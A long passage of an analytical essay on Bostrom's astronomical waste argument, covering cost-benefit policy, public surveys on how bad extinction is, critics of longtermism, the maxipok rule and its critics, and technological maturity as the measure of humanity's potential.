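A policy based on the value of all possible future lives would place heavy burdens on people today. Governments might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. Taxes would rise, while spending on Social Security, medical care and parks would fall. Shulman and Thornley expect voters would soon abandon a government that tried this. Cost-benefit analysis instead reflects what citizens are willing to pay, and US agencies have had to use it for major regulations since Ronald Reagan's presidency.

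They also argue that longtermists would give up little, because many of the best measures against extinction already pass the ordinary test and further measures reduce the risk by less. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research might halve the first probability, and better monitoring might halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but once one is in place, adding the other would reduce it by only 0.25 points.

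The main exception is refuges, which would save few people now alive but might allow humanity to recover from a catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley want governments to fund them as far as citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern. If Americans would contribute an average of $5 a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion annually. Here they follow the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argued in 2017 that cost-benefit analysis should include people's moral commitments. There is some precedent for this. When the US Department of Justice assessed a rule on access to buildings, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to help those who do.

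The claim that longtermists would lose little is hard to check. The example uses invented numbers, and Shulman and Thornley support their comparison of policies with a graph that places each measure only provisionally. More importantly, "almost as much" risk reduction isn't enough for someone who accepts Bostrom's figures. In a future of 10^16 lives, a remaining difference of 0.01 percentage points is worth 10^12 lives. Such a person needs another reason to accept the compromise. Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists ought to respect their fellow citizens' preferences, and that a movement people fear will have little influence.

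One can object from the other side that they offer too stark a choice. Many people who reject extreme sacrifices still think it would be especially terrible for their generation to end human history, whether because of what past generations built or what future ones would lose. These people might reasonably want more prevention than their own safety justifies. The allowance for moral concern partly answers this objection, but it also makes the limit on spending less firm than it looks. The more voters longtermists persuade, the more a government could spend on the far future while still following the rule.

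Willingness to pay is also an awkward standard when most people know little about the risks. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge this widespread ignorance, which makes political support for prevention hard to win. A survey might record a low willingness to pay only because few respondents had thought about the question.

### Other routes to catastrophic risk

Economists and lawyers became interested in catastrophe independently of Bostrom's argument. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* appeared in 2000, before any of his papers on existential risk. It defends calculation as a way to expose inconsistencies in risk policy, but denies that there is an agreed set of principles that could settle every case.

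In 2004 Richard Posner, a US federal judge and Eric Posner's father, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. Shulman and Thornley cite the book as a precedent for their use of cost-benefit analysis. They also credit Posner and Bostrom with roughly the point that full concern for future generations would justify extreme costs today. A prominent lawyer had therefore recognized this implication of the argument within about a year of the publication of *Astronomical Waste*.

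In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that if the probability of extreme damage falls too slowly as the damage grows, the expected loss may have no upper limit. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis then gives no usable answer unless someone caps how bad the worst outcome can be. Sunstein has argued for special precautions against worst-case outcomes when nobody can assign reliable probabilities. Both positions concern how to act under deep uncertainty, and neither depends on an estimate of how many people could live around distant stars.

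*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) goes further and rejects cost-benefit analysis for risks of total ruin. It treats harm that continues forever as infinite, so any nonzero chance of it outweighs any finite gain. This argument has the same structure as the 2013 calculation with its tiny probabilities, but with infinity in place of 10^52 lives. It is less useful for making decisions than Bostrom's finite numbers, which at least allow a comparison. If acting and not acting both carry some risk of ruin, both have infinite expected harm, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either.

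As with the Stern Review, resemblance alone doesn't show that policymakers adopted the astronomical waste argument. A regulator who cites Posner or Weitzman may not have been influenced by it at all.

### How bad the public thinks extinction would be

If government spending should reflect what citizens care about, it matters whether they see extinction as Bostrom does. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with a version of Parfit's comparison. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. Anyone who chose the second difference counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

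The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the question. One version reminded them that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future. Another described that future as very long and better than today in every conceivable way. The table shows the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad among those who had ranked the outcomes as expected.

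| Sample | Plain question | Reminder of the long term | Utopian future |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK public (1,251 people) | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| US public (855) | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students (196) | 37% | not tested | 77% |
| People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) | 86% | not tested | 95% |

Immediate deaths seem to dominate most people's judgement. The British share rose from 23% to 44% when the catastrophe killed zebras instead of humans, and to 47% when it made people sterile instead of killing them. The zebra result was replicated in the US sample, but the sterilisation result (29%) was not significantly different from the result for the plain question.

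The last row of the table comes from people recruited through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups on existential risk, all of whom called existential risk their most important cause. The intuition behind the astronomical waste argument is therefore much more common among people devoted to the subject than among the public. We can't tell from this whether the intuition drew them to the cause or they acquired it there.

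The jump to 77% is weaker evidence of potential support than it looks. Participants in that version are told as fact that survival leads to utopia, but people disagree about whether the future will be good. The US and student samples, which were planned as replications, support the main result, but they come from the same team.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of how much priority people give to preventing extinction, with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. Around two-thirds or more said extinction within a century would be bad, somewhat fewer than the 78% in an earlier US study by Schubert and colleagues. Caviola worked on both projects, so the newer result is only a partly independent check.

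The priority people gave to preventing extinction depended heavily on how they were asked. When one US sample was asked about extinction alone, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When another US sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

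Participants gave preventing extinction a low priority even though they thought extinction was possible. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. When asked how likely extinction would have to be for its prevention to deserve top priority, they gave median answers of 30% and 40% respectively. Under the astronomical waste argument, a tiny fraction of a percentage point would be enough.

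Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's minds. In a study of 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk to a city of one million people. This lowered the probability of extinction they required before making it the top priority, from a median of 20% to 9.5%, but had no significant effect on how they ranked extinction against other issues. In another study of 568 Americans, a 10–15 minute course on expected value changed neither the required probability nor the ranking, but it lowered the median estimate of extinction risk from 12% to 5%.

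The researchers suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but the average scores give some reason to doubt this. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the other issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the untreated group scored +0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second. The change of sign suggests that context affects priorities, even if these two lessons did not. The course also taught people how to multiply probabilities by consequences, whereas the Schubert experiments changed which consequences people thought about. The Schubert experiments found much larger effects, although they measured how bad extinction seemed to people, not how much people thought should be spent on preventing it.

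*Responsibility to future generations* reports surveys from 34 countries in which people expressed concern for future generations even at some cost to the present. But their concern may differ from Bostrom's. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, reports that participants preferred a small humanity that lasts a long time, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger one that ends sooner. Someone with that preference has a strong reason to prevent extinction but little reason to fill a supercluster with people.

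### Critics of longtermism in politics

The argument has also become known through its opponents. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who used to work on existential risk, published essays in 2021 that attacked longtermism as a dangerous guide for people with power. Torres argued that if nearly all value lies in the far future, poverty can look minor, as can climate change that does not end civilisation. Bostrom's passage about saving a billion lives is an obvious target for this criticism. In 2024 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru extended the attack to a wider group of ideologies that they believe motivate the race to build artificial general intelligence.

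Defenders answer that caring about the future doesn't permit ignoring rights or harming others for a speculative gain. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, takes this position in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). This is a fair answer to the charge that longtermism licenses atrocities. It is less effective against the complaint about budgets, because a government can neglect poor people without violating anyone's rights in MacAskill's sense.

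Shulman and Thornley give a more practical answer, since the measures they propose would benefit people alive today. They also concede part of the criticism, which is that longtermists with imperfectly accountable power might use the state to burden the present for the sake of the future. They propose that longtermists publicly commit to stay within the limits set by cost-benefit analysis and citizens' moral concern.

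Shulman and Thornley argue that even if ordinary reasoning already supports the same measures, the astronomical waste argument helps by motivating people. A safer world benefits almost everyone, but the few who campaign for it carry most of the burden and receive a tiny share of the benefit. People who care about the far future are more willing to do that work. On this view, the argument could influence policy without appearing in an official document, which would make its influence very hard to detect.

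Outsiders who use the words "longtermism" or "astronomical waste" to name what they oppose have taken up the term but not the idea, because they describe the reasoning in order to reject it. Gebru is a clearer example than Torres, who learned the ideas inside the community. Such attacks may make adoption of the idea less likely, since an official who wants money for pandemic prevention now has a good reason to talk about COVID-19 and leave out future populations in space.

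## Maxipok, a rule for prioritising humanity's survival

Maxipok turns the astronomical waste argument into an instruction that doesn't refer to stars or future populations. Someone who accepts that an existential catastrophe would be by far the greatest possible loss can ask which option makes it least likely, without estimating the size of the loss before every decision.

### The 2002 and 2013 versions

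In 2002, Bostrom stated maxipok as "maximize the probability of an okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids "existential disaster". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) changes "okay" to "OK" and "disaster" to "catastrophe". It also clarifies that maxipok is a rule of thumb for "impersonal moral action", which aims to benefit humanity as a whole, where the 2002 paper had said only "moral action". So the rule isn't meant for someone deciding whether to keep a promise to a friend.

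Bostrom sets the same limits on both versions. Maxipok is "at best" a rule of thumb that other considerations can override, because preventing existential catastrophe isn't the only moral aim. Its purpose is to help altruists set priorities. Bostrom worried that they would spread their efforts over projects that feel good but achieve little, and that safety work would be neglected because existential risks are abstract and don't yet hurt anyone. In 2002 he also suggested that society should give more credit to people who work on global safety.

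The first section of the 2013 article is titled "The maxipok rule", and the word also appears in the abstract and keywords. Policy specialists who opened the article in *Global Policy* would almost certainly have seen it.

### Comparison with other decision rules

Suppose a new technology could either greatly improve the future or destroy it, and humanity has three options. For illustration, a very good future is worth 100 points and extinction is worth 0, or 1 if people enjoy a huge party first.

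| Option | Chance of an OK outcome | Value if OK | Value if extinct | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use the technology freely | 90% | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Restrict it permanently | 95% | 90 | 0 | 85.5 |
| Use it freely and spend the safety budget on a party | 80% | 100 | 1 | 80.2 |

Expected value favours free use, but maxipok favours restriction because it counts only the chance of an OK outcome, not the 10% by which restriction worsens every surviving future. In 2002 Bostrom called it "a kind of satisficing rule", one that accepts anything good enough. Maxipok ranks options exactly as expected value would if every OK outcome were worth 1 and every catastrophe 0.

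Bostrom objects that maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, implies that we should spend our time partying. No option can rule out extinction completely, since a "vacuum phase transition", a change in the basic state of space, might already be spreading from a distant galaxy and could destroy us without warning. The worst case is therefore extinction whatever we do, so maximin favours whichever option is most pleasant if extinction is coming. Bostrom notes that his objection doesn't necessarily apply to the principle of the same name in welfare economics, which follows the philosopher John Rawls in giving priority to the worst-off.

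The precautionary principle is harder to place in the table because it has so many versions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes decision rules, standards of evidence, and procedures such as reversing the burden of proof. A strict version that forbids any step with a risk of catastrophe would forbid all three options. Sunstein makes this objection in *The Paralyzing Principle*, arguing that there are risks on every side, so universal precaution rules out every step, "including no step at all".

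*Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* discusses a narrower version of maximin that the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends. He recommends maximin only if there is a plausible threat of serious harm, decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, and they care relatively little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee. This version does not apply to the table, where the probabilities are known. If they were unknown, Bostrom's objection would apply again, unless we could set aside remote possibilities such as the phase transition.

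Bostrom accepts a weak form of precaution, in which we should treat an activity as risky if our evidence leaves some chance of harm, even if the activity later turns out to have been safe. He thinks stronger versions, such as those about who has the burden of proof, easily become too simplistic.

Maxipok and precaution both leave it unclear when to stop working on a risk. Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, argues that if a potential harm is extreme enough, there seems to be no limit to the time and money we should spend investigating and managing it. For ordinary risks, institutions can set a limit through fixed procedures, such as rules on the evidence a regulator requires before licensing a drug. Munthe doubts that this works for existential risks, because the harm seems to outweigh any benefit of reaching a decision.

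Read literally, maxipok also sets no limit on spending, because it justifies any amount that makes an OK outcome even slightly more likely. Bostrom avoids this conclusion by allowing for other moral aims, but he doesn't say how much weight they should have. Munthe explores two ways to set a limit. Under one, how much we may sacrifice for precaution depends on whether a "good enough" alternative exists. The other relies on pragmatic reasons for not applying the ideal theory in full, and he finds it slightly more promising.

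### The world government example

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, criticises maxipok from within longtermism. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which small terrorist groups can make weapons able to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times.

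Under maxipok, a world government is preferable to the status quo if it raises the chance of an OK outcome from 99% to 100%. Maximising expected value can lead to the opposite choice. If humanity's survival is worth 1 without a world government and 0.95 with one, the status quo has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, while the world government has an expected value of 1 × 0.95 = 0.95.

MacAskill and Assadi split the change in expected value into two parts:

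ΔEV = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The subscript x stands for the action and b for the baseline, which is the status quo here. The first term is the gain from safety, 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. The second is the change in the quality of the surviving future, 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. Together they give a loss of 0.04.

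The result depends on the numbers. If the extinction risk were 10% instead of 1%, the status quo would be worth only 0.90 and the world government would be the better choice. The example is therefore compatible with making large sacrifices for safety when the danger is great enough. It illustrates that maxipok takes no account of a loss too small to count as an existential catastrophe. A world government that destroyed 95% of the future's value would itself be an existential catastrophe, so maxipok would rule it out.

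### Are there futures in between?

Maxipok would work well if all realistic futures were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible, an assumption MacAskill and Assadi call "Dichotomy". We could then improve the future only by making the good ones more likely. Bostrom had made a similar point, writing that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if many plausible futures lie in between.

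MacAskill and Assadi consider three arguments for Dichotomy:

- Any reasonably good civilisation might gradually improve until it is close to the best possible one. They reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or deliberately avoid hearing the arguments.
- Value might have an upper limit that most surviving civilisations would come close to. But it is much less plausible that there is a limit to how bad things can get, so futures could still differ enormously on the negative side.
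- The best use of resources might be thousands of times better than almost any other, which would make every other future look nearly worthless. The authors are undecided about this.

Their more general objection is that different groups might divide up space. Suppose one group controls 40% of all resources and uses them almost perfectly, while everyone else produces almost nothing of value. The future is then worth about 40% of the maximum. Raising the group's share to 41% would improve the future by one percentage point without preventing any existential catastrophe. This argument works best if there are only a few groups. With millions of groups, the average value they produce might be much the same in every future where humanity survives, and very hard for anyone to change.

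Their last general argument starts from our uncertainty about which theory of value is right and whether societies will converge. If we average a distribution with two separate peaks and one with most of its probability in the middle, the result still has plenty of probability in the middle. They admit that this argument is too quick, because the theories that produce two peaks might also be the ones on which far more is at stake.

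Intermediate futures matter to this debate only if we can make one more likely than another. MacAskill and Assadi think values, institutions or shares of power are at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to die out. Advanced AI systems could copy themselves and enforce a constitution indefinitely, and groups that settle other star systems might find them easy to defend. MacAskill and Assadi recommend working on "grand challenges" rather than focusing only on existential risk. They define grand challenges as events where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

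### Judging a rule of thumb

Bostrom proposed maxipok as a rule of thumb, so a single counterexample doesn't refute it. MacAskill and Assadi test the more precise claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at reducing existential risk. This claim is stronger than what Bostrom wrote, so someone could reject it and still find maxipok useful.

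A fairer test would be whether altruists who follow maxipok do more good than those who follow some other simple rule. The rule "improve whatever is about to become permanent" may be better in theory but harder to apply. Maxipok also makes cooperation easier, because rival governments can agree not to destroy the world without sharing a vision of the future. They would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent.

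Defenders can also accept a weaker form of Dichotomy. Perhaps most permanent mistakes would destroy over 90% of the future's value, which would make them existential catastrophes. Cases like the world government would then be exceptions, and maxipok would usually guide us well. Nobody has a reliable way to count the futures that fall in between, so this part of the dispute depends largely on intuition.

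In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) doubts that much short of extinction has predictable effects over very long periods. Most attempts to change the world permanently have failed, often within years. But she is unsure how far to trust this intuition, since advanced AI could make it much easier to keep a regime in power.

MacAskill replied with his own rough probabilities. He gives a less than 1% chance that something will happen by 2100 that stops life from Earth ever spreading to the stars, partly because an AI that took over would probably settle space itself. He gives more than 50% to an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation, and somewhat less to one whose effects we could predict. These figures don't resolve the dispute about maxipok, because the first excludes many existential catastrophes. For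 example, a permanent, brutal dictatorship that spread to the stars would be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, so under maxipok we should try to prevent it.

A reader's comment on the short version of the paper, *Against Maxipok*, points out a more basic problem, which is that we may not know how to reduce existential risk. For example, it isn't obvious whether to slow AI development or to press on in the hope of making AI safe before someone reckless builds it. This is a serious practical difficulty, but switching to expected value doesn't remove it, because applying that rule requires the same probabilities, plus an estimate of how good each future would be if humanity survived.

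### Looking for maxipok in other fields

Brief searches for "maxipok" in law, economics, climate policy, biomedicine and scientific preprints found no use outside the community where it originated. The searches didn't cover risk-analysis journals separately and could easily have missed the word in the body of a paper, so isolated uses may exist. Criticism of the rule also comes from people who know the community well. Before MacAskill and Assadi, the forum user philosophytorres wrote a post arguing that maxipok could have catastrophic consequences.

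Engineers use a rule of almost the same form as maxipok. *Minimizing the Outage Probability in a Markov Decision Process* (2023) proposes maximising the probability P(G > α) that a system's total gain G exceeds a threshold α, rather than the expected gain. If G were the value of the future and α the boundary of existential catastrophe, this would be maxipok. But the paper addresses a general engineering problem, and its term for the chance of falling short is "outage probability". The similarity shows that the logic of maxipok isn't unique to existential-risk research, but it gives no reason to think that Bostrom influenced the engineers.

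### Possible reasons for its absence

Other fields already had decision rules. Clarke (2015), in *Climate policy decisions under uncertainty*, uses classical ones and treats minimax, which limits the worst possible loss, as equivalent to the precautionary principle. Anthoff and Tol, in *Climate policy under fat-tailed risk*, apply four criteria to the question of how far to cut emissions. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous, considers expected utility, maximin and maximax, which chooses the option with the best possible outcome. In law, Arvidsson (2023) examines the Sancho case, a lawsuit against the Large Hadron Collider by people who feared it might destroy the Earth. The suit alleged violations of a US environmental statute and the precautionary principle.

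Economists have also developed their own ways to choose between catastrophes. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) finds that society shouldn't necessarily avert every catastrophe, even if averting each one would be worth the cost on its own, and proposes a rule for deciding which ones to avert. Like Bostrom's maxipok, the rule sets priorities, but it depends on costs, which maxipok leaves out.

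Still, the existing rules haven't solved every problem. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, asks decision theorists for help with cases where regulators can't assign probabilities, and describes his request as "mildly desperate". Maxipok doesn't fit these cases, because nobody can maximise a probability without some idea of what it is. When regulators have probabilities, they can usually use cost-benefit analysis. Maxipok is most useful in the narrower case where people can compare the chances of catastrophe but can't say how good the surviving futures would be.

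A second possible reason is that no public institution has the job of maximising humanity's chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Agencies deal with particular hazards under particular laws, and Bostrom addressed the rule mainly to altruists choosing where to direct their efforts. This helps explain why no agency has adopted maxipok, but it explains the absence of the word less well. Scholars often discuss principles that no institution follows, and the term "existential risk" appears in a United Nations agreement even though no agency was responsible for it.

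The name may have put people off. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, wanted a slogan for public debate and chose plain English words that readers can grasp without learning a new definition, for the principle that the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it needs to be before we take it seriously. But an invented name can't be the whole problem, because "maximin" is also invented and economists and philosophers use it routinely. Maximin needs only the idea of a worst outcome, whereas maxipok depends on the contested definition of existential catastrophe. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the humanities book *Calamity Theory*, begins its discussion of Bostrom's 2002 paper by objecting to that definition.

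Another, simpler explanation is that people who accept the rule don't need its name. The probability of an OK outcome is one minus the probability of existential catastrophe, so "maximise the probability of an OK outcome" means the same as "minimise existential risk". Munthe, for instance, cites Bostrom's 2013 article for the claim that existential risk should be a "global priority", which is much the same idea in ordinary words. The absence of "maxipok" from other fields is therefore good evidence that the term hasn't spread, but much weaker evidence that the idea hasn't.

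## Technological maturity as a measure of humanity's potential

Maxipok's advice depends on which outcomes count as existential catastrophes. Extinction clearly counts, but it is harder to say when humanity has survived and lost its potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom used technological maturity as the measure, meaning capabilities that give economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.

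Bostrom expects that a mature civilisation could settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology, and build computers able to run simulated human minds and superintelligences. A civilisation counts as mature if it could develop and deploy these technologies easily and quickly once it decided to, even if it never does. "Humanity" here means all intelligent life that began on Earth, so our descendants could be a different species or machines.

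Each of the four classes of existential risk depends on whether and how humanity reaches maturity:

- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before reaching it.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches it. Civilisation might collapse for good, go through endless cycles of collapse and recovery, or level off far below the maximum, which Bostrom calls plateauing.
- **Flawed realisation:** humanity reaches it, but in a way that allows only a small part of the possible value and that nobody can later put right. For example, unconscious machines might replace us and build a rich civilisation that nobody experiences.
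- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches it with good prospects and then loses them permanently, perhaps to hostile aliens.

Under this scheme, dying out isn't always a catastrophe. Bostrom calls it an existential success if a mature civilisation achieves a reasonably large part of its potential and ends only when the universe can no longer support it.

### A good society that stops

Suppose ten billion people agree to stop developing new technology once it is slightly more advanced than today's. They live long, free and happy lives on Earth for a million years, and then humanity dies out.

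Under the 2013 scheme, this scenario is an existential catastrophe because humanity never reaches technological maturity. It most obviously counts as permanent stagnation, although its ending also fits the definition of premature extinction.

Counting life-years makes the reason clearer. A population of ten billion lasting a million years would live 10^16 life-years in total. That is 1% of Bostrom's smallest estimate of what the future could contain, and one part in 10^18 of his estimate for biological humans who settle the accessible universe.

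If a society paused research for a million years, then resumed it and reached technological maturity safely, there would be no existential catastrophe. Bostrom calls a delay of even several million years "brief" compared with the time available for using the universe's resources.

Whether the society has stagnated also depends on when it stops developing technology. If it had first built machines that could quickly invent everything else, it would already be technologically mature, and it could then live the same quiet life without stagnating. The question would then be whether its maturity was flawed. Someone who adds up value across lives would probably say it was, because the society left almost all the available resources unused, but someone who thinks a civilisation can hardly do better than ten billion good lives at a time would say it wasn't.

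The original scenario does not allow for this disagreement. Bostrom defines extinction and stagnation by "purely descriptive criteria", so the society counts as a catastrophe however good we think it was. Yet his general definition of existential risk refers to the loss of potential for *desirable* development. Someone who finds the quiet society highly desirable could therefore accept the general definition but reject the classification of that society as a catastrophe.

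Bostrom concedes that an existential catastrophe isn't bad by definition, and that one could even be beneficial if it prevented something worse. But he also describes the other three classes of existential risk as "of comparable seriousness" to extinction, and most readers will remember that comparison better than the qualification.

### From posthumanity to technological maturity

In 2002, Bostrom sorted existential risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, names partly inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper. Three of these classes relied on "posthumanity", meaning a society of technologically enhanced beings with much longer lives and much greater physical and mental abilities. The four classes only roughly match the later ones.

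| 2002 class | What happens | Closest 2013 class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bangs | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Human extinction |
| Crunches | Human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity | Permanent stagnation |
| Shrieks | Posthumanity arises, but only in a very narrow form compared with what is possible and desirable | Flawed realisation |
| Whimpers | A posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value | Flawed realisation or subsequent ruination |

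*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009), which appeared between the two papers, described a "posthuman condition" as having at least one of several features, such as a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, or psychological suffering becoming rare. This version no longer required anyone to alter human nature. By 2013 the classes referred only to capabilities.

The new term also has a different meaning. A civilisation that could use every enhancement but declined them all would not be posthuman in the 2002 sense, but it could be technologically mature. People may therefore stay as they are, as long as they keep the option to change. Bostrom still thinks permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe.

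The 2013 standard is more demanding in another respect. A civilisation with a trillion people who live for 600 years would easily meet the 2009 description, but under the 2013 standard it would count as permanently stagnant if it stayed at that level forever, far below the feasible maximum.

The treatment of technical difficulty also seems to have changed. In 2002, one kind of crunch was "technological arrest", in which the transition to posthumanity proves so hard that we never manage it. Maturity, by contrast, is relative to what is feasible, so on a natural reading a civilisation that develops everything it can is mature, even if that is disappointingly little.

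Replacing "posthumanity" with the more neutral "technological maturity" is weak evidence of a deliberate strategy to rebrand transhumanism, the view that it is valuable to explore enhanced or posthuman ways of living. There is another possible reason for the change, because the new term separates what a civilisation can do from what it chooses to become, which the old one didn't. Critics of transhumanism might still suspect a rebranding. The change would fit Gleiberman's argument in *Effective Altruism* that the movement's leaders and funders are bringing transhumanism into the mainstream by presenting it as humanitarian work and as protection from existential risks.

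### The technological completion conjecture

It would be odd to call every failure to reach technological maturity a catastrophe if humanity were unlikely to reach it anyway. Bostrom's 2009 technological completion conjecture gives a reason to expect something like maturity. According to the conjecture, humanity will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that any possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops.

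The conjecture concerns capabilities rather than particular inventions. Flight, for example, is a capability that both balloons and aeroplanes provide. Bostrom thinks research priorities affect when a capability arrives but not, in the long run, whether it does. People may reach a neglected capability by an indirect route, or general progress may make the direct route so easy that it takes little effort. The conjecture still allows for a lot of chance, and Bostrom accepts that a rerun of history might not include an Industrial Revolution.

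He also points out two ways the conjecture could be false. Some physically possible technology might be too difficult to develop, even with unlimited time. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though other research continued.

The first possibility has some support from research on complex systems. In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that efforts to make such systems safer often backfire because each safety mechanism adds complexity, which creates new ways for them to fail. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier has argued that software development has already run into a complexity barrier. Humanity might never be able to build some advanced systems if they tolerate no errors and engineers can neither develop them by trial and error nor test their parts separately.

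Bostrom replies that such barriers would have to block every route to a posthuman condition, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. This is a good reply to someone who predicts that technology will level off early, because one open route is enough to prove them wrong. It gives much less support to the conjecture, which covers *all* important basic capabilities and would be refuted if a single one stayed permanently out of reach.

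The other possibility is that people decide to stop developing technology. Bostrom asks how enough people would come to want this, how they could enforce a ban in every country and against every underground movement, and how it could last for tens of thousands of years. If a ban had a 1% chance of breaking down every thousand years, its chance of surviving a million years would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. At that rate, the quiet society of the previous example would almost certainly start inventing again.

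That calculation assumes the risk of breakdown stays constant. Bostrom concedes that a very stable political system with strong powers of surveillance could keep technology from advancing for much longer. In 2009 he wondered whether a society that used mind control or total surveillance to stop progress would already be posthuman. The 2013 scheme mostly resolves this question, because a police state can be very good at surveillance and still fall far short of the feasible maximum.

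Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society largely regardless of what people choose. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) list an "apparent commitment" to it among the faults of the dominant approach to existential risk. Bostrom says that his view doesn't require strong determinism, because culture and institutions influence how technology develops, and people may not use a capability they have. Still, the conjecture is deterministic about the long run. It implies that politics can change the order in which capabilities arrive and what people do with them, but not which ones eventually arrive, unless it stops research altogether. Scholars who think societies can permanently reject some technologies while developing others would dispute this.

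The conjecture is also hard to test, because "important" and "basic" are so vague that a defender can dismiss almost any counterexample as unimportant or not basic. One version of the EA Forum entry *Technological completion conjecture* drops both words and covers every technological capability that the laws of physics allow. That version is clearer but much less plausible, because a single pointless capability that nobody ever developed would make it false.

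### Whose ideal of the future?

Carla Zoe Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk when they circulated the first version of their critique (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), so the criticism came from within the field. They call the dominant framework the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism. On their reading, an existential catastrophe under this approach is essentially a failure to reach stable technological maturity.

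Cremer and Kemp imagine people living sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. The classification puts this future in the same broad category as extinction in a nuclear war, which they expect many people to find unintuitive.

The numbers in Bostrom's 2013 paper strengthen their example. With a billion people, this society would match his smallest estimate of the future. It is a catastrophe only in comparison with futures in which people settle space, run minds on computers, or live much better lives than this society could offer.

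Cremer and Kemp also argue that few people share the beliefs behind the framework. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of World Transhumanist Association members, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. The second figure reflects who joins such associations, not how many other people would accept their values, which Cremer and Kemp acknowledge nobody has measured. They worry that a small group with powerful funders might shape policy for everyone based on an ideal that most people don't hold, though they don't claim that an unpopular view must be wrong.

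In places the paper overstates what Bostrom requires. It says that under his typology failure is "anything but" the full exploration of options and full exploitation of available matter. But Bostrom requires only that a civilisation have capabilities close to the maximum, not that it use them all. He counts a mature civilisation as flawed only if it can achieve no more than a small part of the possible value. A civilisation that left half the galaxies alone might still meet this standard.

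Bostrom had already given a possible reply in 2013, arguing that we may be badly confused about what is valuable and so should preserve and improve our ability to recognise value and steer towards it. On this view, maturity is more a means to whatever wiser people turn out to want than an ideal. He also warned that the shortest path to maturity may not be the safest, since some technologies could be fatal to a civilisation that lacks the insight and coordination to handle them.

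This is a strong argument for not closing off the future, but it less clearly shows that the quiet society is a catastrophe. If each generation there can restart research and decides not to, nobody has destroyed the option. Bostrom's wording doesn't settle the matter, because he first defines existential risk by the "destruction" of potential and a little later by the "failure" to realise it. The quiet society fails to realise its potential, but for most of its history it hasn't destroyed that potential.

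Bostrom also compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. Hovering to save fuel would keep the rocket up longer, but it would eventually crash, so it is better to burn fuel faster and escape Earth's gravity. The comparison works if a society without further progress is bound to fail fairly soon, but less well if that society could last until the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable, perhaps a billion years from now.

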